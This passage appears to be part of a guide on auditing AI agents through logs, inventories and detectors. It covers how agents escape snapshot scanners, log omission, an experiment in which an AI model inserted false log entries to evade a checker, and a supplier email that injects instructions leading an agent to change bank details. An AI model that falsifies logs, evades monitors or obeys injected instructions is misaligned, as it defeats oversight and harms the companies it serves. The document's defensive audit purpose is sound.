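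### How many of the 40 agents stay out of sight

If the example company's 20 daily, 12 monthly and 8 yearly agents run at random times, the expected number without a run in T days is 20e^(−T) + 12e^(−T/30) + 8e^(−T/365). The last column of the table uses the formula for fixed schedules.

| Window | Monthly agents unseen | Yearly agents unseen | Total unseen, random runs | Total unseen, fixed schedules |
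| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 4.4 | 7.4 | About 12 | About 7 |
| 90 days | 0.6 | 6.3 | About 7 | About 6 |
| 180 days | Almost none | 4.9 | About 5 | About 4 |
| 365 days | Almost none | 2.9 | About 3 | None |

The agents that run daily appear in every window. The log of the agents' software described in the previous section covered only about 60 days of the third quarter, so about eight agents would not appear in it.

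Lengthening the window from 30 to 90 days reveals about five more agents. The next 90 days reveal only two, and the 185 days after that another two. The gain slows because agents that run often appear early, and those still missing are the least likely to run on any given day. If runs occur at random, an auditor who has read 30 days of logs can expect to wait about six days for the next new agent. The expected wait is nearly four weeks after 90 days of logs and about four months after a year. The company would need just over two years of logs to bring the expected number of unseen agents below one.

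These are averages, and real agents often break the assumptions behind them, for example by running in bursts. If an agent runs four times a year, the random formula gives a 37% chance that a 90-day window misses it. But if all four runs fall in the same week every year, the chance is close to 75%, because it depends on the number of separate occasions on which the agent runs.

Agents may also run at the same time of year. Suppose all eight yearly agents help with the year-end accounts and run within a few days of each other. A 90-day window at a random time of year misses all eight about three times in four, and otherwise usually catches them all. The average number missed is still about six, but a single window would almost never miss exactly six.

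The calculation also uses the total number of agents, which a real auditor may not know. A 90-day log would contain about 33 names and no evidence that seven more agents exist.

### Agents that fall between snapshots

Agents are easier to miss when a tool takes snapshots instead of logging every run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, measured this effect for agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. Their program, Agent Detector, is meant to scan each computer once an hour. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds and reads information that Windows already holds, such as running programs, network connections and installed software.

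One of its main rules looks for a program that has connected to a known model service and has also started a shell, a program that carries out commands. The rule requires a shell because a simple chat program also connects to a model service. It requires the connection to be to a model service because ordinary developer tools routinely download files and run commands. To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote "behavioural twins", which run the same script as an agent but connect to an ordinary service, such as an index of software packages.

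Their bench contained 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not themselves agents (such as a script that queries a model but has no tools) and 9 harmless workloads, including three twins. Most of the agents sent harmless commands to a shell and contacted a real model service with an invalid key, so the service refused their requests. The bench started each case, waited eight seconds and then observed it for 24, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The table counts a case as detected if a detector found it in most of the five runs.

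| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Components found, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 3 | 0 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software package installation. Agent Detector's score of 12 out of 12 overstates its reliability. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and with only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 74% to 100%. The test conditions also made detection easier, because each scan ran seconds after the agent started and nearly all the agents kept their connection and shell available throughout.

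An intermittent synthetic agent called its model every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call and used a new, short-lived shell each time. Agent Detector found it in three of the five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of the five runs with administrator rights.

Timing caused this apparent effect of privilege, which is odd because an administrator can see more. The scans came at nearly the same moments in every run, and so did the agent's calls. The agent closed its connection about 26 seconds after the start. Across fifteen runs of two versions of the program, Agent Detector found the agent whenever the third scan began before about that point, and missed it whenever that scan began up to a second later.

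To remove the effect, Canale and Soulis made 40 scans while the agent worked for roughly seven minutes, waiting a random 4 to 11 seconds between scans. The agent had a connection open at 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported it at 15, a detection rate of 0.38 across all 40 scans (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.54). Only four scans detected both the connection and a shell. The other detections depended on the model provider, Anthropic, having its own network addresses. If the provider had shared its addresses, the program would have found the agent only at those four scans.

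The interval describes one synthetic agent with one pattern of activity. Nobody has yet measured how much of the time real agents keep a connection open. The 0.38 also applies only while the agent is working. If it works for one hour a day, most hourly scans will find nothing, however good the detector is.

Network engineers have long known about the timing problem. *Network performance measurement with periodic streams* (Raisanen, 2002) warns that regular sampling can coincide repeatedly with other regular behaviour, or that someone may anticipate the samples and manipulate the results. A draft of the same document from the IETF, the internet standards body, recommends unpredictable sampling.

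Suppose an agent in the example company runs for five minutes at the same time every night, and a scanner takes a snapshot at the same minute of every hour. The scanner has an 11 in 12 chance of missing every run in a year. If it instead picks a random minute within each hour, its chance of missing 30 runs in a row is (11/12)^30, or about 7%.

**The ephemeral agent.** Another synthetic agent ran for five seconds, and the scan was designed to come after it had exited, so every detector missed it in every run. Even in normal use, an hourly scan at a random moment would have only a 1 in 720 chance of catching a five-second run. With administrator rights, Agent Detector could also read the traces that Windows keeps of past programs. These showed that Python had run, but that is true of many computers and doesn't identify an agent. Software that records every program as it starts would catch such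 a run, though Canale and Soulis did not test any.

Short-lived programs can also hide where other programs came from. A coding agent was operating the bench, and in an early run Agent Detector attributed one test's tool server to that agent, which had indeed started the test. Canale and Soulis solved this by starting each test through a launcher that exited at once, so the test's parent process was no longer running. An agent that starts its tools in the same way would also break the link to them, intentionally or not.

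Windows lists a connection by its numeric address, and several model providers share addresses with unrelated websites through a content-delivery network. To identify which one a connection goes to, Agent Detector checks the computer's cache of recently looked-up names, where Windows keeps each name for a few minutes at most. In each of three repetitions, Canale and Soulis ran one agent for each of four such providers, kept its connection open and scanned it every 15 seconds for six minutes. All twelve agents stayed connected to the end, but only 168 of the 288 scans attributed the connection to the provider, and none did after 295 seconds. For OpenAI, whose name records last at most a minute, attribution lasted 55 seconds in one repetition and ten seconds in another, and failed from the start in the third.

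When the agents closed their connections between calls, they had to look up the name again. Of the 31 scans that found an agent connected, 25 could attribute the connection. In an hourly scan, an agent that keeps one connection open all day can therefore be harder to identify than one that reconnects often.

Agent Detector also missed two agents for reasons unrelated to timing. One reached its model through an intermediary that wasn't on the program's list of services. The other ran inside a Linux system on the same laptop, where its processes were not visible from Windows.

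Canale and Soulis report that they used one workstation with a consumer edition of Windows and that their bench is too small to rank detectors. They also corrected the program after seeing its results. An early version flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited a setting with a model service's address. A later version missed all four agents whose providers share addresses. Canale and Soulis first blamed a lack of privileges, but the program missed the same agents when run as administrator, and they then found a mistake in how it searched the name cache. For the script and these four agents, the final results show only that the corrections work.

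### What remains when an agent is not running

An auditor can find some dormant agents by looking for the programs, triggers, credentials and permissions they need to run. Most of these remain in place between runs, and many are found outside the runtime logs.

How much evidence an agent leaves when it stops running depends on the kind of agent. Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, with a short home-made Python script that behaved similarly. Claude Code left installed packages, configuration folders and a dated history as well as its running processes. The script left only a connection and a shell, both of which disappear when it stops, so a dormant script may be just one text file among thousands.

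Configuration files are a good place to start. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and keep a list of their tool servers in the user's profile. The list shows what the agent could reach on its next run. Some agents also read lists in individual project folders, which Agent Detector doesn't check. On Windows, the registry (the system's database of settings) lists installed programs and can also hold an agent's settings, such as the address of its model service.

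The most useful trace of an agent that runs once a year is often the scheduled task that starts it, because the task gives the date of the next run. Agent Detector does not read scheduled tasks, so an auditor has to check them separately, along with any schedules in the company's cloud services.

An agent may also have an account in the company's directory. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, records the creation of an agent identity in the audit log and sign-ins in a separate log, according to its documentation. An agent created last week and never used would therefore appear in the audit log but not in the sign-in log. The creation record will expire under the retention rules, but the identity stays in the directory until someone deletes it, so the auditor should also list the identities that exist today.

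Some products compile inventories of agents automatically, but these inventories have gaps. Microsoft Defender lists local agents with the device, the user, the configured tool servers and the times when it first saw and last updated each entry, according to Microsoft's guide. These are not the times when the agent was installed and last run. The inventory covers a fixed list of supported products on Windows and, according to Microsoft's overview, has one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent. If one user runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on the same computer, the inventory has a single entry, so it doesn't show which projects are in daily use and which nobody has opened for a year.

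Inventories of cloud agents can cover more agents, because the platform has a record of what its customers have built. Microsoft states that Defender finds all the custom Copilot Studio agents in an organisation's account. That should include agents that never run. According to another Microsoft page, Defender's inventory table also keeps several dated snapshots of each agent, so an auditor may be able to establish what an agent looked like at an earlier date.

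A current inventory includes dormant agents that the log misses, but it omits deleted ones. According to Microsoft, when an administrator deletes an agent in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the agent disappears from the inventory and its files are permanently deleted. An agent that ran in July and was deleted in August may therefore be in the log but not in the inventory. The company can guard against this by saving a dated copy of the inventory every month.

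### Leftovers that look like agents

Traces outside the log can also point to agents that no longer exist. Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector's findings on the laptop with those of a separate script that listed the AI tools installed there. Three uninstalled tools, Cursor, Ollama and Perplexity Comet, had left folders behind, though Comet's was empty. An auditor who counted configuration folders would have reported three agents that could not run.

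Agent Detector labels such findings "residue" and doesn't alert the user about them, but it can do this only if its information about each product is up to date. An earlier version reported residue from GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which was not installed, because another Copilot product had begun to use the same folder.

Background services can also make an unused agent look active. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found two such services, one for Claude Desktop and one for OpenAI's Codex application, which run whether or not anyone is using the applications. The same scan found that Claude Desktop itself had last run 18 days earlier. Listing it as "active" because its service was running would have wrongly implied that someone was using it.

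The comparison used one laptop and covered only tools the authors expected to find. The separate script also read mostly the same sources as Agent Detector, so both could have missed the same agent.

An auditor can tell leftovers from dormant agents by checking whether the program still exists, whether anything can start it, whether its credentials still work and whether it still has permission to use them. An empty folder fails the first check. The tax agent passes all four in September, eight months after its last run.

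### Registers, owners and credentials

The checks are easier if the company recorded each agent when it was created. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a registration record that includes a unique identifier, the owner, the creation time and the permitted tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds a date for the next review, and recommends that companies revoke an agent's credentials and update the register when they retire it. Both are proposals, and neither shows how complete such registers are in practice. A register will also miss any agent that an employee built without telling anyone.

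It would help if the register also listed each dormant agent's trigger and how often it is expected to run. The auditor of the example company could then compare the register's 40 agents with the roughly 33 in a 90-day log and work out whether each absence was normal. It is normal for a yearly agent to be missing from the log, but if a daily agent is missing, either the agent or the logging has probably failed.

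An old approval may no longer describe what a dormant agent can do. *Authorization Architectures* points out that an agent's reach can grow without any change to its code, for example when someone adds an email tool to an agent approved only to read a calendar. If an agent that runs every January gains such a tool in June, seven months pass before its run logs can show the change. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's current permissions with those the company approved, rather than rely on the record of its last run.

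A company can also run its agents deliberately. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a register that finds agents without a recent evaluation and triggers a new one. For the tax agent, this rule would produce test runs throughout the year and might reveal a fault before January. The evidence for the rule is slight because all six agents in the trial had been evaluated within the seven-day limit, so there was no overdue agent to find.

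Microsoft presents its admin center as a way to find and retire agents that have little value or no owner. If the example company judged value by the last 90 days of activity, it would probably delete most of its yearly agents, some of which may do legally required work. It would be safer to ask the owner before deleting an agent and, if there is no owner, to suspend the agent's access and keep its files and records.

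Credentials are the hardest of these traces to interpret when several agents share them. Ten of the example company's agents use svc-finance. A working credential for that account shows that something can still act through it, but not which of the ten agents can. If the company retires one agent and leaves the credential unchanged for the other nine, any copy the retired agent kept will still work.

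## What an empty log proves

Suppose the example company's auditor wants to know whether any agent changed the bank details of supplier 20417 between July and September. The auditor searches the log and finds no such change. To conclude that no agent made one, the auditor needs three premises:

1. If an agent had made the change, the log would have captured it.
2. If the log had captured the change, the company would still have the record.
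3. If the company still had the record, the search would have matched it.

If all three premises hold, the empty result proves that no agent made the change. But the search can also come back empty when a premise fails, and in that case an agent may have made the change.

### Counterexamples to each premise

A log can look complete and still omit events. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, describe a run in which the model requested three calls in one reply. SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had rejected these calls, so none of them was carried out. But an auditor checking whether the model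 had ever tried to delete a file could search such a log and wrongly conclude that it had not. Dai and colleagues noticed the gap only because they kept a second log, outside SWE-agent, of everything that passed between it and the model.

A company can also lose records that its retention settings should have preserved. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. A person must approve each email beforehand, and an authorization server logs the approvals. The firm loses one hour of the server's log while moving its data to new storage, and no approval survives for an email from that hour. They argue that it would be wrong to report a violation, because the lost records may have included the approval. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

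The third premise fails when a record exists but lacks the detail the auditor is searching for. Zhao and colleagues point out that a draft IETF standard on agent identity requires seven fields in every audit record, and the recipient of an email is not among them. A log that met only this minimum would show that an agent had sent an email, but a search for the recipient's address would find nothing.

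Reading the log more carefully does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues show this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both, and a verdict of "no unapproved emails" would be wrong in the second.

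Signatures and hash chains don't reveal missing entries either, because they protect only the entries that exist. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's log, then made the agent's software omit a message in 14 runs and invent one in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

A missing entry can still be conclusive if the log is complete. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the mail system and the agent's own log both show that the agent sent an email. The authorization server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved the email, and it contains no approval, which establishes a violation. A company can come close to a complete log if its system cannot act without writing a record. For example, a database can save a new account number and its log entry in one step, and cancel both if either fails.

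A missing record can also be a problem whether or not the action took place. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves capacity on a partner's network and then changes its plan. The operator cannot safely continue without knowing whether the agent released the old reservation.

### Detection probability

Auditors are rarely certain that a premise holds. Suppose the example company's auditor estimates a 0.95 chance that the log would have captured the change, a 0.90 chance that the company would have kept a captured record, and a 0.80 chance that the search would have matched a surviving one. The detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have found the change if it had occurred, is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.68.

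Suppose the auditor also thought, before searching, that there was a 20% chance that an agent had made the change. In 1,000 such cases, an agent would have made the change in 200, and the search would find it in 137 of them. The search would find nothing in the other 63, or in the 800 cases where no agent made the change. An empty search therefore lowers the chance that an agent made the change from 20% to 63/863, or about 7%.

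| Detection probability | Changes found, of 200 | Changes missed | Remaining suspicion after an empty search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 50 | 150 | About 16% |
| 0.68 | 137 | 63 | About 7% |
| 0.99 | 198 | 2 | About 0.25% |

In general, if p is the prior suspicion and D the detection probability, the remaining suspicion is

p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)].

This assumes the search never returns a false match. *Missing data as data* illustrates the effect of D with burglaries. If 99% of a town's population report no burglary, that is much better evidence that none occurred than if only 10% do.

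The conclusion also depends on the auditor's initial suspicion. If the supplier had already complained about missing payments, the auditor might begin at 60%, and an empty search with a detection probability (D) of 0.68 would still leave about 32%. Two auditors may reasonably disagree about the starting figure but can still agree on D, which depends on the logs and the search.

Multiplying the three chances is correct when each is conditional on the previous step succeeding, as above. It can give the wrong result if the auditor estimates them separately, for example from the overall reliability of the logging software, the storage and past searches. If the failures tend to coincide, the detection probability can be as high as 0.80, which would leave a suspicion of about 5%. If they never coincide, the detection probability is 0.65, because the three failure rates add up to 0.35, and the remaining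 suspicion would be about 8%.

A more serious error is to apply an average to an unusual action. The chance of capture may be 0.95 because 95% of the agents' actions go through tools connected to the log. If an agent changed the bank details through an unconnected tool, the chance of capture and the detection probability were both zero, and someone who wanted to hide a change would choose such a tool.

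Searching a second log helps if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. Two such logs, each with a detection probability of 0.68, would together miss only about 10% of changes, and finding nothing in either would lower the probability of a change from 20% to about 2%. But if both logs sit on the same storage and the auditor searches them for the same wrong name, the second search may add almost nothing.

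### The rule of three

An auditor may also want to know how often an agent breaks a rule. Suppose it does so in a fraction p of its runs, and that one run does not affect another. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees no violations in n runs can therefore put an approximate upper limit of 3/n on the rate, with 95% confidence.

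This is the rule of three, which researchers use to interpret drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983 and applies it to safety tests of AI models. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

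After 90 days with no logged violations, an auditor can rule out, at about 95% confidence, only average rates above 3/90 violations a day, or about one a month. An agent that breaks a rule once every three months on average still has a 37% chance of a clean 90-day record.

Counting runs instead of days gives the same answer, though it sounds more impressive. If "supplier-data" runs 300 times a month, the auditor has 900 clean runs over three months. The limit is then 3/900, or one violation in 300 runs, which is again about one a month.

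The limit is not an estimate of how often violations occur. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns that using it to assign frequencies can make an unobserved side effect appear more common than it is.

The 3/n limit also assumes that the log would show every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore asks how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the log would show each violation with probability D, the limit becomes roughly 3/(nD). If D is 0.68, 90 days without a logged violation exclude only rates above about once every 20 days.

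A robotics experiment shows how easily a small clean sample can mislead. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a robot's skill passes an exam of 100 episodes only if it causes no safety aborts (emergency stops for unsafe behaviour) and succeeds often enough. The 2026 paper calculates that a skill with a true abort rate of 1% still has a 37% chance of meeting the safety condition. When the researchers tested four borderline skills on 300 more layouts, all four succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from essentially zero to 3–4%. (The paper gives a limit of 3.6% for a clean exam, where the rule of three gives 3%, because it uses a two-sided interval.)

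Clean records are least informative about rare problems. Kaur compares two explanations for 520 clean test results, one with twice the harm rate of the other. Suppose an auditor initially thinks the higher rate has a 20% chance of being correct. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean results lower that chance to about 2%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same results lower it only to 16%.

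The rule of three fails if the agent's behaviour changes during the period. If the company gave "supplier-data" a new model on 1 September, the clean runs in July and August are evidence about the old model. The new one has only 30 clean days, enough to rule out rates above about once every ten days.

The rule can also fail if the behaviour depends on a trigger. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, and no such email arrived in the 90 days. The auditor then has no relevant runs, even if the log contains 900 clean ones. Runs on nearly identical invoices cause a milder version of this problem, because the agent will probably handle them all the same way. An attacker can also choose when to interfere. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite assessment can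 rule out an attacker who waits until a system has passed before interfering.

### Estimating how many agents are on neither list

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the company has 40 agents. If the auditor doesn't know the total, capture-recapture can sometimes estimate it. Ecologists use this method to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has marks. An auditor can use two lists of agents in place of the two catches.

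Suppose the example company has no register of its agents. The 90-day log contains 33, an automatic inventory lists 32, and 30 are on both lists. Of the inventory's 32 agents, 30 also appear in the log, which is about 94%. If the log contains the same share of all the company's agents, the total is

33 × 32/30 = 35.2.

The two lists together contain 35 of the 40 agents, but the estimate suggests that the auditor has found nearly all of them.

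The method assumes that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, which is false here. The five missing agents are scripts that employees wrote without registering them, so the inventory omits them. Each runs about once a year, and none ran during the period the log covers, so the log omits them too. If the lists had been independent, only about 26 agents would have been on both, and the estimate would have been about 40.

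The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the mistake. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 36 agents, which excludes the true number. The formula allows for chance differences between the lists, but not for anything that makes both lists miss the same agents.

Other errors raise the estimate. If the auditor failed to recognise five of the 30 shared agents because they had different names on the two lists, the overlap would shrink to 25 and the estimate would rise to 42. That is closer to the truth, but only because two errors partly cancel out. The estimate also rises when the lists cover different places. An inventory of cloud agents and a scan of laptops may have almost no agents in common, and the formula would then give a total that is far too large.

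The auditor can test the estimate against a third list that depends on neither registration nor recent activity, such as the scheduled tasks on the company's computers. If even one agent on it is missing from the first two lists, the company has at least 36 agents and the estimate of 35 was too low. When the same kinds of agent tend to be missing from the first two lists, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

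### Recording when a source was not watching

Software can make false conclusions from missing records less likely by logging when it wasn't monitoring. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents a program that combines an agent's own records with independent snapshots of the computer's processes and network connections. The program aims to treat gaps between snapshots as limitations, never as evidence that nothing happened. It also distinguishes between network monitoring that was available, degraded, unavailable, not sampled or not requested, so an auditor who finds no connections can tell whether the program looked for any.

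Missing records can also lead an auditor to blame the wrong process. ExecWeave has an optional function that links an agent's command to the process that carried it out, but only if exactly one recorded process fits. When Wong and Chen tested it on artificial records that omitted the true process, the function could link the command to a similar process if only one remained. Auditors make the same mistake if they see only one agent running in the log and conclude that no other agent could have acted.

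Brömme's intrusion-detection design counts a missing approval as Unobserved instead of Unknown only if the source meets four conditions. The source must have been working and reliable during the relevant period, which the design records separately as source health. It must also have been set to capture that kind of event, have no known gaps or omissions, and have identities and times precise enough to match.

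Brömme includes Unknown cases in the denominator when calculating the share of required events that have a matching record. Suppose the company's rules required ten approvals, and the auditor classes seven as Observed, one as Unobserved and two as Unknown. The share is 7/10. Leaving out the two Unknown approvals would raise it to 7/8 and reward the company for a log that nobody could check.

These conditions still require someone to know where the log has gaps. Before Datadog tested Copilot Studio, an auditor who trusted Microsoft's documentation could have classed a missing authentication change as Unobserved, even though the log wasn't recording such changes.

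### Measuring detection with test actions

Any company can test its own logs as Datadog did, by performing actions and then searching for the records. Suppose the example company makes 100 harmless changes to the bank details of fictitious suppliers, using the same tools as its agents, and keeps a separate list of them. A day later, 95 are in the log. After 80 days, 86 of those records remain. An auditor who has not seen the list then searches for bank changes in the usual way and finds 68. The detection probability for these changes is 0.68, and the company knows how many were missed or lost at each step. The auditor should count a change as found only if the record has enough detail to identify it.

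Wong and Chen measured detection in this way for ExecWeave's snapshots. They started short-lived processes at random moments, 30 for each combination of lifetime and snapshot interval, and counted how many the program detected. The fourth column below is a simple prediction, the lifetime divided by the interval.

| Typical lifetime | Snapshot interval | Detected, of 30 | Predicted share | Measured share (95% interval) |
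| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 | 82% | 60% (42–75%) |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 | 3% | 0% (0–11%) |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 | 61% | 70% (52–83%) |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 | 53% | 43% (27–61%) |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 100% | 100% (89–100%) |

The prediction is roughly right for most rows but too high for the first. Wong and Chen note that operating system delays can make the real gap between snapshots longer than the setting, which is a good reason to measure detection instead of relying on settings. They tested only Linux, where monitoring made three test workloads take between 62% and 409% longer.

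A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 agent logs and asked AI models whether each log was faithful to the run. One model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the untouched ones. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. An auditor testing a search should therefore include some periods with no planted actions.

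Dai and colleagues had much better results when they compared each agent's log mechanically with their outside log. In runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. To make sure this check wasn't too lenient, they compared clean logs with the outside logs of the wrong runs, and it flagged all 199.

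Even so, the 64 out of 66 result was a poor predictor of how well the comparison would catch deliberate evasion, because test actions measure detection only for actions like the ones the tester thought of. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert false entries that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 entries with newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log. After the first round, the researchers changed one line of the program, and the new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

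A test shows only how logging works on the day of the test. Because Microsoft's fix to Copilot Studio didn't last, a successful test in October 2025 would have been misleading by December. If the test uses a fictitious supplier, that supplier may also go through different checks from a real one, or the agent may recognise the test.

Repeating the tests throughout the audit period reduces the timing problem, but strong claims need many tests. If the example company plants one action a week for 90 days and later finds all 13, the chance of missing an action could still be about 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of finding an action is at least 99%, the company would need to plant about 300 actions over the same period, more than three a day, and find them all.

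## Shared identities: why the name in the log may not be the actor

A log entry may not identify the agent that acted, although the earlier sections assumed that it did. Ten of the example company's agents share the account svc-finance, and when any of them makes a change, the accounting system logs it under that name.

### What the user field proves

When a request to change a bank account reaches the accounting system, the system checks that the identity system issued the accompanying access token, that the token hasn't expired, and that the token's account may edit suppliers. It then makes the change and copies that account's name into the user field of the log. It doesn't check which program sent the token. The field therefore proves that someone or something presented a valid credential for svc-finance, but not who or what presented it.

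A valid credential also doesn't prove that anybody authorised the action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes between the two in its advice to companies that deploy agents. The account svc-finance can edit every supplier because some of the ten agents need to, but the accounting system will also accept edits from the agents that don't.

A user field is even weaker evidence when the agent's software writes the caller's name into the request and the receiving system trusts it. The agent can then choose whose name appears. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) warns about such systems. An auditor should check whether a system takes the name from the credential it verified or from text that the caller supplied.

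### Five answers to "who acted"

The question "Who changed the account number?" has at least five correct answers. The table lists them for the bank change in the first section, where a supplier's email led the agent "supplier-data" to edit the record for supplier 20417.

| Meaning of "who" | Answer for this change | What the company needs it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The credential | An access token for svc-finance | To know which access to cut off |
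| The run | Conversation 5512 | To see what the agent read and what else it did |
| The agent | "supplier-data", version 2.3 | To know which instructions and tools to correct |
| The person who asked | Someone outside the company, who sent the email | To judge whether the request was legitimate |
| The owner | The employee who deployed the agent and maintains it | To know who must explain and repair it |

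The accounting system's log contains only the first answer. The second and third are in the agent's software, the fourth is in the mailbox, and the fifth is in a register of agents, if the company has one.

The table doesn't include the employee who approved the change in the chat application. That employee neither requested nor made the change, but an auditor may still need the name, and many companies can't reliably supply it. Delinea (2026), which sells identity security software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders at organisations that use AI. Only 36% said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to a named person who had authorised it.

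The version of the model is a separate fact about the agent. If the company replaces the model behind "supplier-data" overnight, all five answers can stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes. An experiment by Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, shows how large the change can be. Their agents did office work for a hotel, and some received a message that falsely claimed the authority to demand another hotel's data. An older OpenAI model obeyed in all 18 trials in which its tools allowed it to. Three newer OpenAI models refused in all 15 of theirs. (The newer models reached their tools through a different kind of connection, which may have contributed.)

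It can be hard to establish which model an agent used. For one model in the experiment, Baig and colleagues had only a self-reported identifier, because the software around the model didn't expose the setting. Oswal and Cadeddu treat an agent's composition, including its model, tools and software libraries, as a separate question, because a system could correctly identify an agent and log all its actions without revealing that someone had replaced one of its components the day before.

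### How identities merge

Agents and people can end up sharing a name in several ways. The log lines below are invented examples of what a system might record when an agent acts on it.

| Arrangement | Sample log line | Who may have acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several agents use one service account | `16:42:10 user=svc-finance action=change-bank-account supplier=31186` | Any of ten agents |
| An agent uses an employee's login | `10:32:51 user=m.keller action=export-customers rows=4120` | The employee, or an agent the employee built |
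| Many agents go through one gateway | `11:05:20 client=agent-gateway action=read-invoice invoice=88213` | Any agent connected to the gateway |
| An outside integration holds tokens for many customers | `22:14:08 app=website-chat action=list-all-data-types` | The integration, or anyone who obtained its token |
| An agent uses a credential issued to another | `14:20:03 session=731 action=read-bookings` | An agent in session 731, or one from another session |

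In the first four lines, the name is correct but covers too many possible actors. The last line can be worse for an investigation because it points to a single session, which may be the wrong one.

Agents often use an employee's login because that is the easiest way to set them up. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data that Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Employees build agents inside project trackers, sales software and automation tools, and many of these agents use their builder's access. Because the agents run on these platforms' computers, software that monitors the company's laptops doesn't detect them. An agent may also keep its access after its creator moves to another job.

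Oswal and Cadeddu go further and call such an agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's in every later log. This slightly overstates the problem, since an export at 3 a.m. or forty edits in one second would suggest software. But an agent that edits one record during office hours leaves the same log entry as the employee would. Nobody can then tell from the log which of them made the edit, so the employee could blame the agent for their own action or be blamed for the agent's.

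Gateways cause the same loss of detail, but for a better reason. Baig and colleagues stopped their agents from reading the hotel database directly by giving the only password to a tool server, which made each query for them. In a design like this, the database's log lists every query under the tool server's name, and only the tool server can record which agent asked. The company can therefore trace a query to an agent only as long as it keeps the tool server's log.

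If the gateway's log is missing, an auditor can try to match the database entries to agents by time. This works when only one agent was active, but usually fails when a dozen agents sent requests in the same second.

### How common sharing is

The best-documented survey on this question is by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, which received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, gives these answers to a question about how an agent's identity is represented when it acts:

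| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
| --- | --- |
| An identity for the application or workload | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to more than 100% because one organisation can use several arrangements. The 43% is a share of organisations, not of agents, so a company with one agent on a shared account and fifty on their own accounts would count towards it.

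In the detailed survey results, 32% said they could distinguish agents' activity from people's "very clearly". Baron's summary also describes the other 68% of organisations as unable to clearly distinguish the two, but that group may include people who could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, though only 25% agreed strongly. The survey did not test any of these answers. A company could test its own ability by choosing twenty old log entries and trying to trace each one.

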